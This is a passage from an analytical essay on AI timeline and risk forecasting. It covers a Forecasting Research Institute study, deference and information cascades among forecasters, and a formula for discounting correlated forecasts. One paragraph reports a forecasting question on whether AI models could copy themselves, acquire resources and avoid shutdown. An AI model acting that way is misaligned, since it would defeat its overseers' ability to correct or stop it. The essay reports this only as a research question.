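One criticism of the tournament was that participants had to cover too many subjects. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute therefore brought 22 people together to discuss only AI. It asked them to estimate the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation would not recover.

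| | Sceptics | Concerned participants |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 superforecasters and 2 experts | 11 experts |
| How the institute found them | Low forecasts in the tournament | Referrals from Open Philanthropy staff and other effective altruists |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median forecast at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median forecast after eight weeks | 0.12% | 20% |

In percentage points, the gap shrank by a fifth, nearly all of it because the concerned side moved. As a ratio, it fell from 250 to about 167. The institute concluded that neither side had moved substantially towards the other. Argument can't explain all of the change, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed this to the new attention to AI risk among policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. Anyone who followed the news could have made the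 same revision without meeting a sceptic.

Each side could summarise the other's arguments, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the disagreement well. They started from different assumptions. Sceptics tended to think that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants noted that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones. Concerned participants were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

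The institute picked sceptics for their low forecasts and asked for referrals to people who could argue thoughtfully for concern, so the 250-fold gap does not measure the effect of belonging to effective altruism. Concerned people would have filled the second group even if most effective altruists had been sceptics. Karger said the institute used referrals partly because critics thought the tournament's experts had not represented the case for concern well. Referrals made sense for a debate, but they make the sample useless for estimating how common concern is.

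Referral also makes agreement within the group harder to interpret. Staff at a funder recommend people whose work they know and respect, and those people may well know one another. If all eleven had named the same obstacle to AI safety, some of them might have taken the idea from the same colleague, who might also have recommended them for the study.

In the study, people with opposed views argued seriously for eight weeks, and their views did not move far. Colleagues at a forecasting organisation usually start closer together, have reasons to trust each other and may talk for years. Members of a group can gradually converge while still resisting their opponents, so the result doesn't rule out strong influence within a producer.

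Participants' views on what would change their minds hint at influence within groups. The institute asked them to find "cruxes", questions that would mostly be resolved by 2030 and would shift their forecasts the most. For both sides, a highly informative question was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. The institute thought the more likely reason was that a trusted person's change of mind would signal surprising new evidence, rather than that participants simply deferred to friends, but it left separating the two to future work. For someone counting forecasts, either reason means that one person's revision can lead to several others.

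Another crux was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar body would find that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics put the chance of this at about 1%, but said such a finding would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. The concerned side would also have changed its forecast considerably. Both sides were willing to rely on the same producer's findings, but they expected to go on disagreeing. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would be expected to close only 1.2 percentage points of a 22.7-point gap.

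These groups disagreed less about whether powerful AI would arrive than about what it would do. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned participants 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant domains. So people from different communities can give similar forecasts for a milestone and very different ones for the danger that follows. The study is weak evidence about agreement on timelines, because someone who expects such an AI in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2070 could both give 90% for 2100. Expectations about when AI would far surpass humans were in fact one of the main sources of disagreement about risk. Over the next thousand years, however, the sceptics and the concerned participants gave similar chances (30% and 40%) to a set of very bad outcomes from AI.

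The study has its own ties to the producers. Open Philanthropy paid for it, and Eli Lifland, Jaime Sevilla and Holden Karnofsky were among those who commented on the report. A map of the field should therefore include the researchers who study it, though these ties don't make the study's numbers wrong.

### Who defers to whom

Deference could make forecasts agree even among people who have never met. Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that only a small fraction of the people who state a timeline have worked out their own. If others treat these timelines as independent impressions, a whole community may be relying on about ten people without realising it. Clarke worried that this would make people too confident, and that those who talk to each other most would converge "without good reason". Clarke also thought some clustering could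 be useful, because separate groups can do serious work on different assumptions.

An extreme version of this is an information cascade, in which people reasonably ignore their own evidence. Suppose each person has private evidence that points to the right answer two times out of three, and they announce their views one at a time. If the first two both say that AGI will arrive before 2035, a third person whose evidence points the other way should still agree with them, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Everyone after that should agree too, whatever their own evidence. Forty matching forecasts would then contain the evidence of only two people, and there is a one-in-five chance that both were misled. A reply to Clarke quotes a laboratory experiment in which cascades formed regularly. Some began with misleading evidence and continued even after better evidence appeared.

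Evan Gaensbauer described a real case in another reply. In 2018, over a dozen people told him that AI would soon pass a certain threshold. When he asked why, they said that smart people they trusted believed it. He spoke to a couple of those trusted people, who had heard it from other smart people and, ultimately, from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later. This account relies on Gaensbauer's memory, but it shows that a dozen people's opinions can come from a single source and still be correct.

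Deference can also be hard to notice in oneself. Someone who hears that AI is ten years away because of three technical trends may believe that the trends persuaded them, when they mostly trusted the speaker, who may have left out the counterarguments. When a study asks forecasters to separate their independent impressions from their final views, they may therefore sincerely report a borrowed opinion as their own.

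*Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports a survey in which 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum named, in order, the three people they deferred to most. Respondents most often named Ajeya Cotra and themselves, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, named about twice as often as anyone below them. Giving three points to a first choice, two to a second and one to a third changed the order slightly but not the overall picture.

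This supports Clarke's general warning more than the figure of ten. Apart from the respondents themselves, five people dominated the answers. Clarke judged that three of them (Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky) relied on similar assumptions and grouped them under Open Philanthropy. Cotra, Kokotajlo and Christiano are also among the seven people who account for the known staff ties between the producers. Some of the people who connect these organisations are therefore people whose judgment others rely on, which makes a mistake by one of them likely to spread further.

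But the respondents claimed more independence than Clarke had expected. They also named a greater variety of people, and gave less weight to Metaculus and to AI Impacts' expert surveys, than Clarke had expected. One commenter compared the results with weights that Epoch had published, and found that Epoch relied less on Cotra than the respondents did, and more on Metaculus and on Samotsvety, a group of forecasters.

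The survey has serious limits. Anyone who saw the post could answer, and people proud of having their own view may have been keener to. It didn't ask how much weight respondents gave each name, or where they drew the line between deferring and working something out for themselves. It recorded only direct trust, so if a respondent trusted a friend who trusted Cotra, only the friend was counted. The answers date from October 2022, before ChatGPT, so the top names may well have changed.

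Deference can also push forecast dates later. Kokotajlo once polled readers of one of his posts on their timelines, asking for both their independent impressions and their views after considering other people's opinions. The independent impressions had notably shorter timelines. He called this weak evidence, which seems fair for an informal poll of people who had chosen to read him. He argued that cascades had made people's timelines longer, partly because those who expected AI within 15 years often kept quiet. The person he was debating feared a cascade towards short timelines, because people were presenting them as normal without publishing much evidence.

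The readers who answered Kokotajlo's poll shifted as a group towards later dates, which suggests that they were deferring to people outside the group or adding some caution. If they had deferred only to each other, early dates would have moved later and late dates earlier, leaving the average about where it was. Kokotajlo's own forecast of August 2026 also moved later when he deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt.

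Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten reported both his original and revised estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction. He lowered his estimate from 33% to 20–25% after the tournament's much lower figures came out, and said he would go no lower. A reader who averages his revised estimate with the tournament's counts the tournament twice. Readers can avoid this by using the 33% instead, but only because he published it.

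One of Clarke's readers proposed an experiment to measure how people defer. Researchers would ask participants for the probability of some claim about AI, show them another person's estimate, and ask again. Under a simple rule, participants should multiply their old odds by the other person's. Someone at even odds who sees an estimate of 2 to 1 should move to 2 to 1, and a second estimate of 2 to 1 should move them to 4 to 1. The second move is right only if the two estimates were based on different evidence. Researchers could test whether people account for this by showing some participants that both estimates were based on the same chart. The experiment wouldn't require the names or addresses of any forecasters.

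### Differences between communities and regions

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) examined affiliation through experts' knowledge of AI safety instead of their membership in groups. It found that many AI experts, though skilled in machine learning, had little exposure to the main concepts of AI safety, and that those least familiar with them were also the least concerned about catastrophe. The paper suggests that this gap in knowledge influences how people judge the risk, but the same association would appear if only worried people read about safety. A reply to Clarke makes the same point with an example from philosophy, where about 70% of philosophers of religion accept or lean towards theism, compared with 16% of respondents to a survey of philosophers in general. Studying the arguments for God may persuade some people, but believers are surely also more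 likely to choose the subject.

In summer 2022, Metaculus forecasters gave a 30% chance to a global catastrophe much like the one in the tournament, while the tournament's superforecasters gave 9%. Astral Codex Ten suggested that this might be because Metaculus is especially popular with rationalists who worry about existential risk. This is plausible but untested, and small differences between the two questions might explain part of the gap. Over the next year, Metaculus' estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe rose from 6% to 15%. When the Forecasting Research Institute went back to a few tournament participants in May 2023, most of them didn't want to change their forecasts. If both groups saw the same news, it evidently didn't affect them equally, so shared evidence won't always make forecasters agree.

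The best-known regional difference comes from AI Impacts' 2016 survey, which Katja Grace and colleagues published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018). They asked researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans. The overall median was 45 years, or 2061. Respondents from Asia expected it in about 30 years and those from North America in about 74, although both groups had published at the same conferences and presumably read much of the same research.

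That is strong evidence that where people come from can be related to their forecasts, but it is little help in judging whether office conversations affect them. The survey classified people by the region of their undergraduate university, and many researchers move abroad afterwards. Someone who studied in Beijing and then worked in California for ten years would count as Asian. The gap could come from differences in education, public attitudes to technology or how people understood the question. The survey also compared continents, so it does not show whether forecast producers in Berkeley differ from similar people elsewhere.

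### Fund managers and stock analysts

Finance has better evidence on place because funds must regularly disclose their holdings. In *Thy Neighbor's Portfolio*, Hong, Kubik and Stein (2005) found that a fund manager was more likely to buy or sell a stock in a given quarter if other managers in the same city were doing the same. This held even when the company was far from the city, so a preference for local businesses can't explain it. They suggest that managers share ideas by word of mouth, though managers in one city might also hear the same presentation or read the same local newspaper.

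Pool, Stoffman and Yonker (2015) addressed much of that objection in *The People in Your Neighborhood* by comparing managers who lived in the same neighbourhood with managers who lived in different neighbourhoods of the same city. The neighbours' portfolios and trades were considerably more similar, although both groups had access to the same local newspapers and events. The stocks that neighbours bought also did better than the ones they sold, which suggests that they were exchanging useful information as well as copying one another.

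Social ties can help stock analysts too. In *Sell-Side School Ties*, Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy (2010) found that analysts gave better recommendations on companies when they had attended the same university as a senior manager. In 2000, American regulators banned companies from giving important information to selected analysts before the public. The advantage then almost disappeared in the United States but persisted in Britain, which had made no such change. The most natural explanation is that managers had been passing private information to analysts from their old universities. If a shared education had helped only by making analysts and managers think alike, the advantage would have continued after the ban.

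These results make it more plausible that sharing a building or a social circle affects AI forecasts, but the effect is probably not the same size as among fund managers. Researchers can observe thousands of trades by hundreds of fund managers, but only a few dozen people forecast AI professionally, and some of them publish a new predicted date only every few months. AI forecasters may also wait years to learn whether they were right, while a fund manager learns within months whether a stock was a good choice.

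The findings about useful information seem relevant because AI companies keep much of their progress private. A forecaster who knows people at Anthropic or METR may hear of a trend before it is public, which would make the forecast more accurate but less independent. Pool and colleagues' comparison would also be worth repeating, using workplaces instead of home addresses. Researchers could compare forecasters who work at Constellation with those who work elsewhere in Berkeley. If the Constellation forecasters' dates were closer together, the city's general atmosphere couldn't explain the difference, but Constellation's choice of members still could.

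## How much to discount forecasts that agree

Fund managers and AI forecasters both pick up ideas from the people around them, so forecasts that agree usually contain less evidence than their number suggests. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows how to calculate the smaller number of independent forecasts that would be worth as much as a given set of partly dependent ones.

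### The effective number of forecasts

Suppose *n* forecasters are equally accurate, so each one's error has the same variance, σ². Suppose also that every pair has the same error correlation *r*, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same error. The error of the average forecast is the sum of the individual errors divided by *n*, and its variance is

(1/n²) × [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r]

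On the left, nσ² comes from each forecaster's own error, and n(n − 1)rσ² comes from the errors that pairs of forecasters share. The average of *m* independent forecasts of the same accuracy would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two variances equal gives the effective number of forecasts:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The last column below supposes that each forecast has a standard error of four years on its own.

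| Error correlation | Three forecasts are worth | Six forecasts are worth | Most that any number can be worth | Standard error of the average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 6 | No limit | 1.6 years |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3 | 5 | 2.3 years |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2 | 3.1 years |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 3.7 years |

Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by *n* gives 1 / (r + (1 − r)/n). As *n* grows, (1 − r)/n shrinks towards zero, so the effective number approaches 1/r but never exceeds it. At r = 0.5, a thousand forecasts are worth slightly less than two independent ones. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, called it surprising how little an additional correlated expert usually adds.

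A high *r* is a reason to be less certain of the average date, but not to move it. Diebold, Mora and Shin note in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* (2025) that the simple average is still the best combination when forecasters are equally accurate and equally correlated. A reader who learns that six forecasters used the same chart should therefore widen the range around their average date. Moving that date later would require evidence that the chart gives dates that are too early.

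The formula also helps explain why a less accurate outsider can be valuable. If two forecasters each have an error variance of 1 and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average of their forecasts has an error variance of 0.90. Adding a third forecaster just like them lowers it only to 0.87, while adding one whose error variance is 1.5 but whose errors are uncorrelated with theirs lowers it to 0.57.

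### Why we don't know the error correlation

Economists know fairly well how correlated their forecast errors are because they have decades of results. Diebold and colleagues used the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has run every quarter since 1968 and now has about 40 participants. For forecasts up to a year ahead, they estimated this correlation (*r*) at 0.80 to 0.84 for economic growth and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation. Forty growth forecasts are therefore worth about 1.2 independent ones, and forty inflation forecasts about 1.6.

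Diebold and colleagues attribute the correlation to overlapping information. Events that nobody could have foreseen, such as some recessions, can also contribute by pushing everyone's errors the same way. A correlation of 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that economists copy one another.

AI forecasters have no comparable record, and how closely they agree can't replace it. Suppose each forecaster's error is the sum of a part that everyone shares and a part of their own. Then

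r = shared variance / (shared variance + individual variance)

The errors in a set of forecasts have a shared part and an individual part, and only the individual part affects how spread out the dates are. If the individual part has a standard deviation of two years, the correlation between errors (r) is 0.2 when the shared part has a standard deviation of one year, and 0.8 when it has a standard deviation of four years. The forecasts would look equally close together in both cases.

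A map of ties wouldn't give us *r* either, because no formula turns an adviser's role or a shared office into a correlation. It also omits correlation in the evidence forecasters use, which may be the main cause of correlation in their forecasts. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, modelled experts who each combine several pieces of evidence, and found that the correlation between those pieces was central to the correlation between experts. For example, one forecaster might look only at METR's time horizons and another only at Epoch's index. In the model, if the two measures have a correlation of 0.8, so do the forecasters' estimates, even if the two people have never met. Random mistakes that add a quarter to the variance of each person's estimates lower the correlation to 0.64, so careless forecasters can look more independent than careful ones.

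That model describes the correlation between estimates, which is different from the correlation between their errors. Estimates can correlate just because they all follow the truth. Broomell and Budescu cite a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its annual advertising pages from the same five facts, and their estimates had an average correlation of 0.60. Putting that figure straight into the formula for *r* would be a mistake.

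Measuring *r* precisely requires many questions whose answers are known. If two forecasters' errors on ten such questions had a correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.2 to 0.9. With 40 questions, it would still run from about 0.2 to 0.7. Even these intervals are too narrow for AI, because one unexpectedly good model can affect the answers to most of a year's questions. A forecast of when AI will automate AI research resolves only once, perhaps decades from now, and forecasters who make similar errors about next year's benchmarks may not make similar errors about 2040.

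According to *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data*, estimating experts' skill and correlation from a short record can make their combined forecast worse than a simpler method. But ignoring dependence is also risky, since Winkler (1981), in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, found that the combined forecast is quite sensitive to it. The sensible course is to try a low and a high value of *r* and see whether the conclusion changes.

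### A procedure for reading agreeing reports

Before using the formula, a reader can find out a good deal about how the reports depend on one another.

1. Check that the reports answer the same question, then trace the main numbers in each to their source.
2. Compare the authors, reviewers and people thanked. Note who could have seen whose draft.
3. Look for each forecaster's independent impression as well as their final view.
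4. Group the reports that rest on the same source, and count each group once. If a report in the group adds evidence of its own, count that separately.
5. Work out the conclusion with a low *r* and a high one, such as 0.2 and 0.8, and say that both are assumptions.

Three reports available in November 2026 show how useful the first step can be. Epoch AI's *Impact Report 2025* describes a potential acceleration in AI capabilities near April 2024, and Epoch has estimated that the growth rate rose by 90%. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate. The AI Futures Project then forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Epoch's and METR's estimates are the same size, but they are for changes about 18 months apart. If both are right, there were two accelerations, and neither estimate is evidence for the size of the other.

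Epoch's finding therefore doesn't count as evidence on whether progress sped up after October 2025. METR's report was the main reason for the AI Futures Project's new dates, so those two belong in one group, although the project's own extrapolations add some evidence. Whatever the value of *r*, a reader who began with three reports has one main source, METR's report, and its figure came from Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index.

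The formula is more useful for three forecasts from early 2026 of when AI will take over AI research. Ajeya Cotra's median was early 2030, Ryan Greenblatt's was early 2031, and Thomas Kwa's model gave about 2032. The three forecasts use similar but not identical milestones.

Cotra, Greenblatt and Kwa have all worked at METR, and Cotra and Greenblatt both reviewed *AI 2027*. Greenblatt reported Cotra's date alongside his own, so he knew hers by the time he published. Kwa's date came from a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model, so his forecast and that project's belong in one group. But the three forecasts didn't all come from a single calculation, so it is reasonable to count them separately and assume some correlation.

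Their average is about the start of 2031. Suppose, for illustration, each forecast has a standard error of four years and the errors follow a bell curve.

| Assumption | Effective number | Chance that AI research is automated by the start of 2035 | Chance that it takes longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent forecasts | 3 | 96% | 4% |
| r = 0.2 | 2.1 | 93% | 7% |
| r = 0.8 | 1.2 | 86% | 14% |
| One forecast alone | 1 | 84% | 16% |

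Readers can ignore *r* if they only need to know whether automation before 2035 is more likely than not, but not if they are planning for the possibility that it takes longer, because the chance of that more than triples between the first row and the third. The figures in the last column are all probably too low, because they assume a bell curve and real forecasts allow for very long delays.

### The risk of discounting too much

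A reader can also discount too much. If the true error correlation is 0.2 and the reader assumes 0.8, six forecasts count as 1.2 independent forecasts instead of 3, which discards 60% of the evidence. Long lists of ties make this mistake easy because they look like proof of a high correlation.

METR faced criticism of this kind in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed it as an outside auditor of AI companies. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports criticism of METR's relationship with the large AI companies and points out that METR employs people who used to work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that several of its main funders have links to effective altruism. These facts are relevant to judging an auditor, but they don't show that any particular measurement is wrong. One better reason to doubt METR's time horizons is that it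 timed human experts on only a small number of long tasks.

Ties can also give forecasters evidence. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools. METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions. Working in Anthropic's offices gives those six people more chances to absorb its employees' views, but it also lets them see things no outsider can. Automatically giving less weight to connected forecasters would therefore discount some of the best-informed ones.

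Two forecasters with no recorded ties should not get an *r* of zero by default. That would give their agreement too much weight, because forecasters can make similar errors without knowing each other. Professional economists work for many different employers, yet the errors in their growth forecasts have a correlation of about 0.8. In AI Digest's survey, many respondents underestimated AI companies' revenue because they had extended the same trend.

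A better rule is to discount only the claims that readers take on trust. If Kokotajlo argues that a trend will continue because companies have already ordered the chips, readers can check the orders regardless of his social ties. But if he only says that 2028 feels right, readers are relying on his judgment, and the next person to say 2028 adds less evidence if they got the date from him.

### What the producers disclose

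METR, Epoch AI and Coefficient Giving all publish information about possible conflicts of interest. This information mostly covers money and decisions that could favour someone, so it is only partly useful for judging whether forecasts are independent.

METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and, in its reports assessing companies, to disclose any that remain. It can't accept donations made by employees of the leading AI companies or at their direction. These rules are a strong safeguard against METR favouring Anthropic when assessing it, but readers can't tell from them whether two METR employees worked out their AI timelines separately.

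Epoch AI gives the most detail about its finances. *Our Funding* lists donors of $70,000 or more, with nearly all the amounts, and paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. Coefficient Giving has provided about $48 million, roughly 96% of the donations with a stated amount. Epoch also discloses that it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, so it may profit if AI does well. It commits to disclosing research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry, but the page doesn't cover relationships between Epoch's staff and other producers.

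Epoch drew criticism for waiting until 20 December 2024 to disclose OpenAI's support for its FrontierMath benchmark. By then, OpenAI was already using the benchmark to show off its o3 model. Slashdot's *AI Benchmarking Organization Criticized for Waiting to Disclose Funding from OpenAI* quotes an Epoch contractor who said that many contributors to the benchmark hadn't known about the support. A disclosure helps most if it comes with the result, before others have relied on that result.

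Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* goes furthest on personal relationships. Anyone who investigates grants must list relevant family members, romantic partners, close friends, past employers and mentors, and update the list at least yearly. The organization's lawyers can then recommend an independent reviewer or remove the person from the decision. The policy acknowledges that close ties can give staff useful context. It also generally discourages staff from joining grantees' boards, though this wouldn't apply to former staff such as Tom Davidson, who is on Epoch's board. The public can see a summary of the policy but not the lists, which are meant to protect grant decisions rather than forecasts.

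Reading the disclosures together can reveal ties that no single disclosure shows. For example, the Survival and Flourishing Fund has supported METR, Epoch and the AI Futures Project. This shared funder is a weak tie, but a reader would have to compare three websites to find it.

Ordinary conflict-of-interest rules are designed for people who might gain from a particular answer. But two forecasters with nothing to gain can still share an error because one borrowed the other's growth rate, and the rules don't address that. *COI policies for grantmakers* makes a similar point about funders, whose staff may belong to the same social community as the people asking for money. MIT's *Policy and Procedures on Conflicts of Interest in Research* (2025) stresses that a conflict doesn't imply wrongdoing, and that managing one depends on full and prompt disclosure.

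Research funders already use a format that forecasters could adapt. *Conflict-of-Interest Checklist*, a working list for people who suggest grant reviewers, covers shared institutions, recent coauthors, doctoral advisers and recent collaborators, with time limits for some of them. A useful disclosure for an AI forecast would include each author's jobs, board seats and advisory roles at other forecast producers, with dates, along with recent coauthors and shared funders. It would leave out homes and private relationships unless the people concerned had chosen to publish them.

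In the second part, the authors would explain how they reached their date. They would give the source of each main input, name the people who commented on the draft and say whether those comments changed the date. Each author would also give their independent impression next to their final forecast. Kokotajlo published much of this in August 2026, including which of his inputs reflected deference to colleagues. Readers can rerun his calculation without the deference, which a list of his past employers wouldn't let them do.
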